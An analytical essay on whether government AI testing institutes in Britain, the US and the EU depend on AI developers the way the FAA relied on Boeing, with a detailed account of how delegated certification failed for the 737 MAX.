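# Whether government AI institutes are drifting toward aviation-style dependence on developers

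## How aviation delegation works and what government AI institutes do

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers and officials on their risks. Several countries have set one up since 2023. The institutes examine systems built by private developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They rely on those same developers for early access to models, test results, information on how the systems were built and many of their experienced staff. Aviation regulators have relied on aircraft makers for far longer and let the makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. Two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of this arrangement. It matters whether AI institutes are drifting toward the same kind of dependence, because heads of government have begun to act on their advice. In *Letter to Prime Minister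 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the two directors of Britain's institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves highly uncertain. The prime minister cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and called for a G20 accord (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). If the companies under examination control what an institute can see, such a warning may come late or not at all, and ministers would have no easy way to know that it was overdue.

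### One part, from test rig to certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. It may authorise a private person or organisation, known as a designee, to make some findings on its behalf. Its scheme for companies is the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Suppose a company with an ODA is designing an airliner, and a rule requires a bracket on the cargo door to carry a given load without breaking.

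Before a company can act on the FAA's behalf, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA) (2005) requires it to satisfy the FAA that it has the facilities, staff and experience for the functions it wants to take on. The FAA may grant the authorisation only where there is a need for the delegation. The company also submits a procedures manual for the FAA's approval. The manual lists the functions that the company's ODA unit, an identifiable group of two or more people inside the firm, may perform. The unit may not perform any other functions on the FAA's behalf.

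Then the company's design engineers load the bracket in a test rig, run the stress calculations and write up the results. They would have to show that the part meets the rule with or without delegation. The file next goes to an ODA unit member, who is usually paid by the same company. The member decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether the evidence establishes that the bracket meets the rule. The FAA has delegated this decision, which is called a finding of compliance.

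The company pays unit members, but they ultimately answer to the FAA while they do delegated work, according to *Organization Designation Authorization* by the law firm Adams and Reese. The company must give them enough authority to do that work and protect it from conflicting duties and other interference. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44736*, the FAA assigns its own safety staff to advise the unit members who make delegated findings, and neither the FAA nor the company may forbid the two groups to talk to each other.

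The FAA keeps some findings, called retained items, for itself, and no unit member may issue an approval until the FAA has made them. The unit would probably make the finding for an ordinary metal bracket, but might not for one made of an untried material. When the findings for the whole design are complete, the FAA reviews the unit's data package and assesses the unit's work. It issues the type certificate, which is the approval of the design, only if it agrees with the conclusions.

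The units have more authority after a design is approved. They may not issue an original production certificate, which is the permission to build to an approved design, but according to Adams and Reese they may determine that a finished product matches its design and is safe to operate. The FAA's page *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* describes the companies in the scheme as issuing certificates and conducting certain inspections for the agency. The FAA therefore issues the certificate for the design but only some of the certificates that follow, and an FAA employee may never look at a given part.

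The FAA may inspect the company's facilities, products and records at any time and for any reason, and may suspend or end the authorisation for any reason. The company must report any condition that could make a product unsafe, and must investigate when the FAA tells it to. Routine audits can be infrequent, since the U.S. Code requires the FAA to audit each unit only once every seven years, though it may choose to do so more often.

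The FAA delegates partly to reduce its workload. Its latest procedures, quoted in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) by NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, state that managing organisations takes less effort than managing many individual designees. The Department of Transportation OIG (2015), the department's internal watchdog, traces organisational delegation in the US back to 1956. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created ODA, which widened the range of tasks that companies could take on and increased the number of companies that could apply. NATA reports that the FAA will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of ODAs.

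Aviation regulators also delegate because manufacturers have more expertise in their own designs. The people who designed a new aircraft door know it best, and a regulator that wanted equal knowledge of every design would need to hire a second set of designers. Both reasons for delegating apply to AI with little change, since models arrive quickly and the people able to test them can earn far more at the companies that build them.

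### Three institutes and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its own profile, it tests leading models before their public release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches ways to make AI safer. It reports £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to national computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

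The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) ranks AISI among the biggest and best-funded government efforts of its kind and reports that it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026. The article also states that AISI has no regulatory power and that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. This seems to conflict with the institute's claim to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if developers discuss their plans and safeguards but withhold training details, but in that case the developers decide what to disclose.

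The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a fraction of the money. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the episode. Most writing about the centre still uses the older name.

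NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assessing foreign systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. The tasks do not include approving models. The evaluations focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

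Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. At a hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn much more at private firms.

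Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House in June about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months in office, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST would fill in. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

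These troubles come from CAISI's own government, which can undermine the centre's independence without any company's involvement, so they are not evidence of dependence on developers. But some critics in the Associated Press story fear that officials could mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expect that a place closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

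The EU AI Office is much closer to a regulator. According to the OECD, the European Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024 to oversee the EU's AI Act, and especially to supervise general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission counts more than 140 staff in the office, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from the Cypriot newspaper Politis, counts 71 people in the two units most relevant to enforcement, which handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. One outside assessment, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

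The AI Office does not approve models before release, but the AI Act gives it powers over their providers, including the power to have a model restricted or withdrawn. AISI in London and CAISI in Washington have no such powers. They issue no certificates and cannot approve a model or stop its release, so a developer that gets a bad report from either can put the model on sale the next day without breaking any of their rules. In November 2026, the British prime minister asked AI companies to be more open and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

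### Delegation, dependence and capture

People who compare AI testing with aviation tend to conflate three ideas. One is *delegation*, in which a regulator with legal authority assigns some of its findings to someone outside it and remains responsible for them. The bracket is an example. On this definition, AISI and CAISI cannot delegate, because they have no legally binding findings to hand over. They may resemble the FAA in other ways, but they cannot have an equivalent of its ODA scheme.

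*Dependence* is a wider idea. A public body depends on a company if it cannot do its work once the company withdraws something it supplies, such as access, data or staff. For example, Britain's new biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) from techUK, the technology industry's trade body. A gift of that size creates reliance, but the programme is dependent only if it could not continue without the credits at a cost the government would accept.

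*Capture* means that a public body has come to serve the interests of the companies it examines. Dependence can lead to capture but does not prove it. Capture is hard to judge at CAISI because its official tasks include acting as industry's main point of contact in the government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Staff who speak up for American companies overseas are therefore following instructions. Showing capture would take stronger evidence, such as officials softening a finding because a developer disliked it.

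Depending on a company, lacking power over it and being captured by it are separate problems. Suppose an inspector can refuse a certificate but gets all her data from the manufacturer. She has power over the manufacturer but depends on it, and a laboratory of her own would help. Suppose a tester has a good laboratory and his own data but can't refuse anything. He is independent but has no power, and would need a law to give him some. Neither is captured, though the inspector would be if she began approving weak applications to spare the manufacturer a delay, and the tester would be if he hid a bad result in the hope of a job. The worry about AISI and CAISI is that they may have both weaknesses, since they can't refuse anything and the models they test come from the developers.

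### Five questions, and what would count as drift

"Aviation-style dependence" is too vague to check against evidence, so this section splits it into five questions. Rough answers for American aircraft follow.

1. **Who grants access?** The FAA needs no invitation, because it may inspect an ODA holder whenever it likes.
2. **Who runs the tests?** Mostly the maker, whose own ODA unit then judges many of the results.
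3. **Who supplies the facts?** The maker again, under a legal duty to keep records open to the FAA and to report unsafe conditions.
4. **Who employs the experts?** The maker usually pays the unit members, and the FAA pays the people who advise and oversee them.
5. **Who decides?** The FAA decides on the type certificate and the retained items, and the unit decides on much of the rest.

The FAA relies heavily on companies for tests, facts and people. When this works, it is because the law gives the FAA access and the final decision. An AI institute could rely on developers far less for its testing and still be in a weaker position than the FAA, if it has access only with developers' consent and decides nothing.

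*Drift* is a change over time in the answers. Examples would be a developer narrowing the access it once allowed, or an institute accepting a developer-run evaluation (a test that the model's own maker designs, carries out and reports) where it used to run its own. AISI's need for developers' agreement to get models doesn't by itself show drift, because the same could have been true in 2023. The answers can also move in opposite directions at once. The extra £120 million should let AISI run more of its own tests, but it doesn't change who decides whether AISI gets access to models.

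## Three views of the institutes' reliance on developers

Few people who argue about AI institutes mention aviation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to model AI regulation on the FAA. Others compare AI with medicines, cars or nuclear energy, or make no comparison. But they are arguing about a problem that aviation regulators know well, which is how far a public body can judge a product when it needs the maker's help to examine it.

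Critics think that the institutes' reliance on developers already weakens oversight. Defenders think that a friendly, voluntary relationship teaches governments things they could not learn otherwise. Anthropic and the American think tank Third Way think the problem is mainly that governments lack power, and they want governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. These views overlap, since some critics of the reliance also want a regulator with strong powers.

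### Reliance weakens oversight

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that researches data and AI, put the critics' case in a July 2026 report. It credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that AISI still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Dangers that AISI identifies may therefore go unaddressed. The Ada Lovelace researchers want a dedicated UK regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm.

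Shakeel Hashim had made a similar complaint in April, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.5, and AISI had not been able to verify the final version of the model's safeguards. Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and that developers have no obligation to listen to testers. He thinks no developer should be the one to decide on such a release. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he praised the companies for letting outsiders test their models.

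In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) applies the criticism to CAISI. She concludes that the centre's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence, because it relies on voluntary agreements and acts as industry's contact point in government. She thinks the reliance goes well beyond access to models. Private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Even METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, takes computing credits from developers it works with. Hatheway would like a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and steady funding.

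She compares AI with medicines, where drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison supports her argument less than she suggests, because the companies still run the trials. This is closer to aviation, where the maker tests and the regulator sets the terms, than to testing by an independent laboratory.

Put together, the critics' argument runs like this:

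1. An institute can test only the models that developers choose to provide, for as long as they choose to provide them.
2. It also needs information that only the developers hold.
3. An institute that needs a company's goodwill will hesitate to press that company hard.
4. Developers may ignore whatever the institute finds.
5. Therefore an institute's tests are a weak check on developers, however good its testers are.

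Plenty of evidence supports the claim about access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the White House reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned only after 17 days. Two months before the request, researchers had warned MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since listed ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including statutory powers for model access and independent verification of developers' safety claims.

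The critics can cite AISI's own directors on the institutes' reliance on developers for information. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that much of the data in the directors' November letter to the prime minister came from developers' internal assessments. The directors also told him that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. A test shortly before a public launch would miss all of that internal use.

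The claim about goodwill is much weaker. AISI has published findings that must have been unwelcome to a developer, including a way to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its warning about Anthropic's Mythos model is weaker evidence that it is willing to displease developers, since Anthropic had already called the model too dangerous to release. The interruption in September doesn't support the claim either, because the companies were responding to a White House request, not punishing AISI for a critical report.

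A critic could correctly reply that outsiders can't tell from published findings which tests AISI never asked to run or which sentences it toned down, but that also makes the claim almost impossible to check. The critics would do better to drop it, since their conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even a completely fearless institute could test only what developers gave it, and developers could still ignore the results.

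The critics disagree about what to do next. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to compel developers to cooperate, rather than relying on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would take legislation and suggest that AISI focus less on testing models before release. AISI could instead help private testing firms grow, for example, or research ways to verify what AI systems and their makers are doing. It would then depend less on developers, but it would also do less of the testing that gives governments an early look at new models.

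### Closeness gives governments knowledge

Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". Hashim used nearly the same phrase to attack the current arrangement. Both want independent checks on companies, but they disagree about whether voluntary testing provides them.

British ministers favour working closely with developers. In the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's method as working directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a system is widely used. He wanted scientists inside government to understand the systems as they evolved, not after the fact. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since asked the companies to work with AISI on new standards, according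 to 10 Downing Street. CAISI's voluntary agreements in Washington are based on the same idea.

Marta Granados Hernández makes the fullest case in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). AISI recruited people from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which she thinks helped build the companies' trust. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to share models before deployment. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were gone by the release. Governments also contribute to the exchange, because their testers can draw on national security information that developers don't have.

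Granados Hernández is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google owns one of the developers whose models AISI tests, which is a reason to check her examples. She admits that AISI cannot impose decisions on anyone and does not cover every kind of threat.

The defence, in its strongest form, has four premises:

1. The people who built a model know things about it that outsiders could not work out by testing the finished product.
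2. They will tell more to testers who understand the work and have no power to punish them.
3. Testers who see a model early can report its flaws while the developer still has time to fix them.
4. A company has little reason to capture a body that issues no licences.
5. Therefore governments learn more from a voluntary relationship than from a hostile one, with little danger of capture.

The fourth premise is that developers have less reason to influence the institutes than aircraft makers have to influence their regulator. None of these defenders spells it out, but it follows from the lack of power that Granados Hernández concedes, and it is their best answer to the aviation comparison. An aircraft maker can lose a lot of money while it waits for a certificate, so it has a strong motive to make its regulator more accommodating, whereas a developer that annoys AISI can still launch its model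 on schedule.

But a developer can still benefit from a body that issues no licences, because it can tell customers and ministers that a government institute tested its model. Many of them will take this as reassurance without asking what the test covered. The institute, in turn, is far less useful to ministers if developers stop giving it models to test. An unspoken bargain is therefore possible, in which the institute keeps its reports polite in exchange for continued access.

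The defenders can answer that such a bargain would destroy what the company wanted from it, since a good report from AISI reassures people only because AISI also publishes bad ones. Mint's *AI oversight* also reports that many of the staff took a pay cut to join from AI companies, and that many privately want more government intervention in the technology. That would be odd in a body that had come to serve developers, but the evidence is one columnist's account of what people bound by strict non-disclosure agreements say in private. A developer with a launch next week may also care more about getting a good report now than about protecting AISI's reputation. Developers seem to have less reason to capture AISI than aircraft makers have to capture the FAA, but it doesn't follow that they have little reason.

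Another difficulty for the defenders is that the relationship may not last. In October Narayan announced that AISI was again testing the latest models. Asked about access, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome would be, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was confident about the latest generation of models but did not claim that Britain could insist on seeing the next one.

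### Governments need the power to block a release

In June 2026 Anthropic published proposals that would give governments much more authority over companies like itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so early rules could easily have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived, and his main example is Mythos's ability to find flaws in software.

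He compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a licensed private organisation, would have to test each model above a certain size for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high standards.

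Third Way reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, and argues that a model that fails a mandatory review should not reach the public. Developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, and he thinks CAISI's budget is too small to assess models systematically.

Sexton also argues that the US government already has a veto and uses it badly. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton wants CAISI or licensed private verifiers to run a predictable process, replacing decisions that may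 depend on a developer's relationship with the White House.

If we set these proposals beside the way the FAA works, we get an argument against the phrase "aviation-style dependence" itself:

1. A regulator can safely rely on companies for tests and staff if it can inspect them, refuse approval and take back the work it delegated.
2. The FAA can do all of this. AISI and CAISI can do none of it, so the comparison flatters them: the FAA delegated part of a power that they never had.
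3. Advanced models now pose dangers serious enough to justify such a power.
4. Therefore governments should create a power to block dangerous releases.

Amodei and Sexton base their argument mainly on the danger and on developers' freedom to ignore voluntary testing. Neither calls the comparison with aviation flattering. Their argument applies much less to the EU AI Office, which can already have a model restricted or withdrawn.

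Its weakest premise is that legal power makes reliance safe. The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX and still approved it. An agency that learns about a model only from its developer may approve whatever the developer describes well, and the public may then trust that model more than an untested one. The power to block a model can also serve political ends. Sexton admits that giving it to the executive branch could lead to more interventions like the one against Fable 5.

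Supporters can reply that the power changes what a company is willing to reveal. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would entitle an independent evaluator to see the developer's most capable models and an uncensored version of its latest risk report, and to get reasonable answers to relevant questions. If the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly, the agency could treat this as a violation. A developer that stalled could then face a ban on releasing its next model, whereas today it would face at most criticism in AISI's report. Sexton would also raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year. These measures deal fairly well with a company that withholds something the evaluator has asked for, but they do less about problems the evaluator doesn't know to ask about.

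### How close Anthropic's proposal comes to the FAA

Amodei's essay sounds closer to the aviation model than Anthropic's detailed framework does. Under the framework, a developer would test its own models and publish the results. No agency would have to approve each model in advance, the way the FAA approves an airliner's design. The developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, but these reports may come only every six months, so a new model could be on sale before a review covering it is published.

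The agency could act if it found one of four violations. Three concern the process: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, and too little time or access for a proper evaluation. The fourth occurs when the developer or evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. Penalties could include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

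One optional safeguard in the framework, "cabined discretion", would make the agency less like the FAA. The agency could not seek a penalty based on its own assessment of risk. Suppose government scientists tested a model and thought it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the developer and its evaluator both disagreed. If everyone had followed the process correctly, the agency could do nothing. The FAA, by contrast, may reject a company's conclusions about a design. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to act as the evaluator, which would solve the problem if the agency's own findings then counted. It also offers several other options and suggests that governments might start with lighter rules.

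Anthropic would be one of the regulated companies, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposed thresholds count against the simplest version of this charge because they would exempt small rivals. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The option that limits the agency's judgment is a better reason for suspicion, since any company that expected regulation would like it.

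Anthropic's conduct shows how little a voluntary commitment can guarantee. The company has written that it already submits its systems to CAISI and AISI for evaluation before deployment.

In September 2026, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The White House's request explains at least part of this. Even so, a company that campaigns for outside testing could not or would not guarantee it, which is a fair argument for making the testing mandatory.

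OpenAI has asked for more government rules too, but under its proposal an evaluator could not block a deployment. Anthropic's evaluator couldn't either, though a bad enough report from it would give a government agency grounds to act. OpenAI also wants to report incidents of misbehaviour by its models to the federal government, according to Mint, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an American-led forum to set standards, according to CEPA. Incident reports would give officials more facts, and common standards would make test results easier to compare, but developers would still decide whether to release their models.

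### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about how much power a government should have, which evidence won't settle, but much of the rest depends on facts that people can check.

One question is whether access is becoming less secure and, if so, who is responsible. The critics' case is stronger if developers are narrowing access for their own reasons. If the US government is causing the interruptions, part of AISI's problem is that it depends on a foreign government, and a British law compelling access could subject an American company to conflicting orders from the two governments.

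The defenders' argument depends on companies telling a trusted tester more than they would tell an inspector. So far this is mostly an assumption. The EU AI Office has legal powers and AISI does not, so comparing what each learns about the same model would be a good test.

It also matters whether developers fix the problems the institutes find, and whether the institutes can confirm the fixes. The defenders' best example is GPT-5, and the critics' is GPT-5.5. A record of how often AISI gets to retest the final version would show which case is more typical.

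Proving capture would require evidence that an institute had softened, delayed or dropped a finding to please a developer. Neither Hashim nor Hatheway reports such a case. A documented example would strengthen the critics' case more than general warnings about goodwill.

Finally, supporters of a blocking power need to know whether it protects a regulator that gets most of its facts from the company it regulates. No AI institute has used such a power long enough to show whether it does, but the FAA had one throughout the certification of the 737 MAX.

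## What went wrong with delegation at Boeing

The FAA approved the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed everyone on board, 346 people in total. In both cases, new flight-control software had forced the nose down, and the FAA had left safety documents about that software to Boeing's ODA unit.

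The FAA did not understand the software it was approving, and the evidence points more strongly to this as the cause of the crashes than to delegation in general. Boeing knew more about the software, had no duty to share some of the important information, and stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA examined it closely.

Two inquiries supply most of the evidence. The FAA commissioned the first, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. Boeing and the FAA briefed the team, which also spent two weeks reviewing documents that Boeing held. The team examined only the flight controls.

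The second inquiry produced the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff worked for 18 months, collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and its language is much harsher than the technical team's. But it quotes internal Boeing emails and minutes at length, and that evidence matters more than the report's tone.

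### How the software grew

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. In some tight turns at high speed, the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling rules. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

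Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move a little over one degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to handle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the four seconds to FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The review team could find no study that justified these numbers. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight.

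Boeing had early evidence against the assumption. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, Boeing's term for a member of its ODA unit, agreed with the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the possible cost at $200 million to nearly $400 million.

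The biggest change came in March 2016, when two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed, because the MAX was not meeting the rules on how an aircraft should behave near a stall. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

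After the redesign, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the change, later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. So even if the FAA had asked Teal about MCAS, it might not have learned of the danger.

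Some people at Boeing did notice possible problems with MCAS. In December 2015, a unit member asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor data, but Boeing's test pilots discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

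The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times, and on the Ethiopian flight it activated four times. Others had also made mistakes. A Florida repair firm had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked its certificate over poor records and unproven facilities. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before the crash, when a third pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

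### The delegated finding

The FAA initially let Boeing's ODA unit accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, which set out how a company will show that a design meets the rules. It delegated more as the project went on, including the safety documents related to MCAS, which it had at first retained. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

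The safety assessment contained at least one step that an outside engineer might have challenged. It classified a failure of MCAS as "hazardous", which meant that the probability had to be no higher than one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. To get there, it combined the probability that the system would fail with a probability of one in a thousand that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

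10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

By this reasoning, the system itself could have a failure probability as high as one in ten thousand. The technical team noted that this was not the industry's standard approach. The team believed the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for showing that a system was reliable enough.

Still, an FAA engineer might not have stopped MCAS. The engineer would have had the FAA's own four-second guidance and would have read certification plans that Boeing had never updated to describe the low-speed version. Decisions the FAA made itself also went badly. Its officials approved removing MCAS from the manual, and they excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system after the company argued that it would be impractical and expensive on the 737. According to the committee, such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion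 in both accidents.

Delegating the MCAS documents probably removed a chance to catch the flaw. But the technical team also concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and oversees the work properly. Having a government employee sign the same incomplete file would have helped little.

### Information that never reached the FAA

Of the four proposed causes, missing information is the best documented. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the details reached them scattered across several documents and offices. FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's submissions which signals MCAS used, how it was built or how far it could move the stabiliser.

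Boeing delivered its hazard assessment too late for the FAA to have a real chance to influence the design, and it delivered only a summary. The reasoning and many of the assumptions were in internal documents called coordination sheets. The ten-second simulator result appeared in at least six of these sheets between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the House committee that it had found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, and explained that it was not required to share them. At least four unit members knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA either.

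The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA staff had been fully informed, they would have demanded an issue paper, a formal document that the FAA uses to settle how a company must show compliance on a difficult point. This would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. That is a judgment about something that did not happen, but it comes from specialists in several countries who had studied the design.

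The FAA shares the blame. Its offices communicated badly with one another, and the committee concluded that the agency had not asked enough questions. The FAA had the legal right to inspect Boeing's records and could have demanded the coordination sheets, but it did not know that they contained anything important. Even an inspector with unlimited access to a company's files may need someone at the company to identify the relevant ones.

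A disclosure rule would have helped with the simulator result, but another episode shows that it might not have been enough. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing told its supplier that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. A unit member agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and by the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with alerts that did not work. The approved design required a working alert, so Boeing was already breaking a rule. The committee complained in September 2020 that the FAA had still not held Boeing accountable.

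### Pressure on employees

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing compiled the results of an internal survey of its unit members, who were supposed to be acting for the government. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

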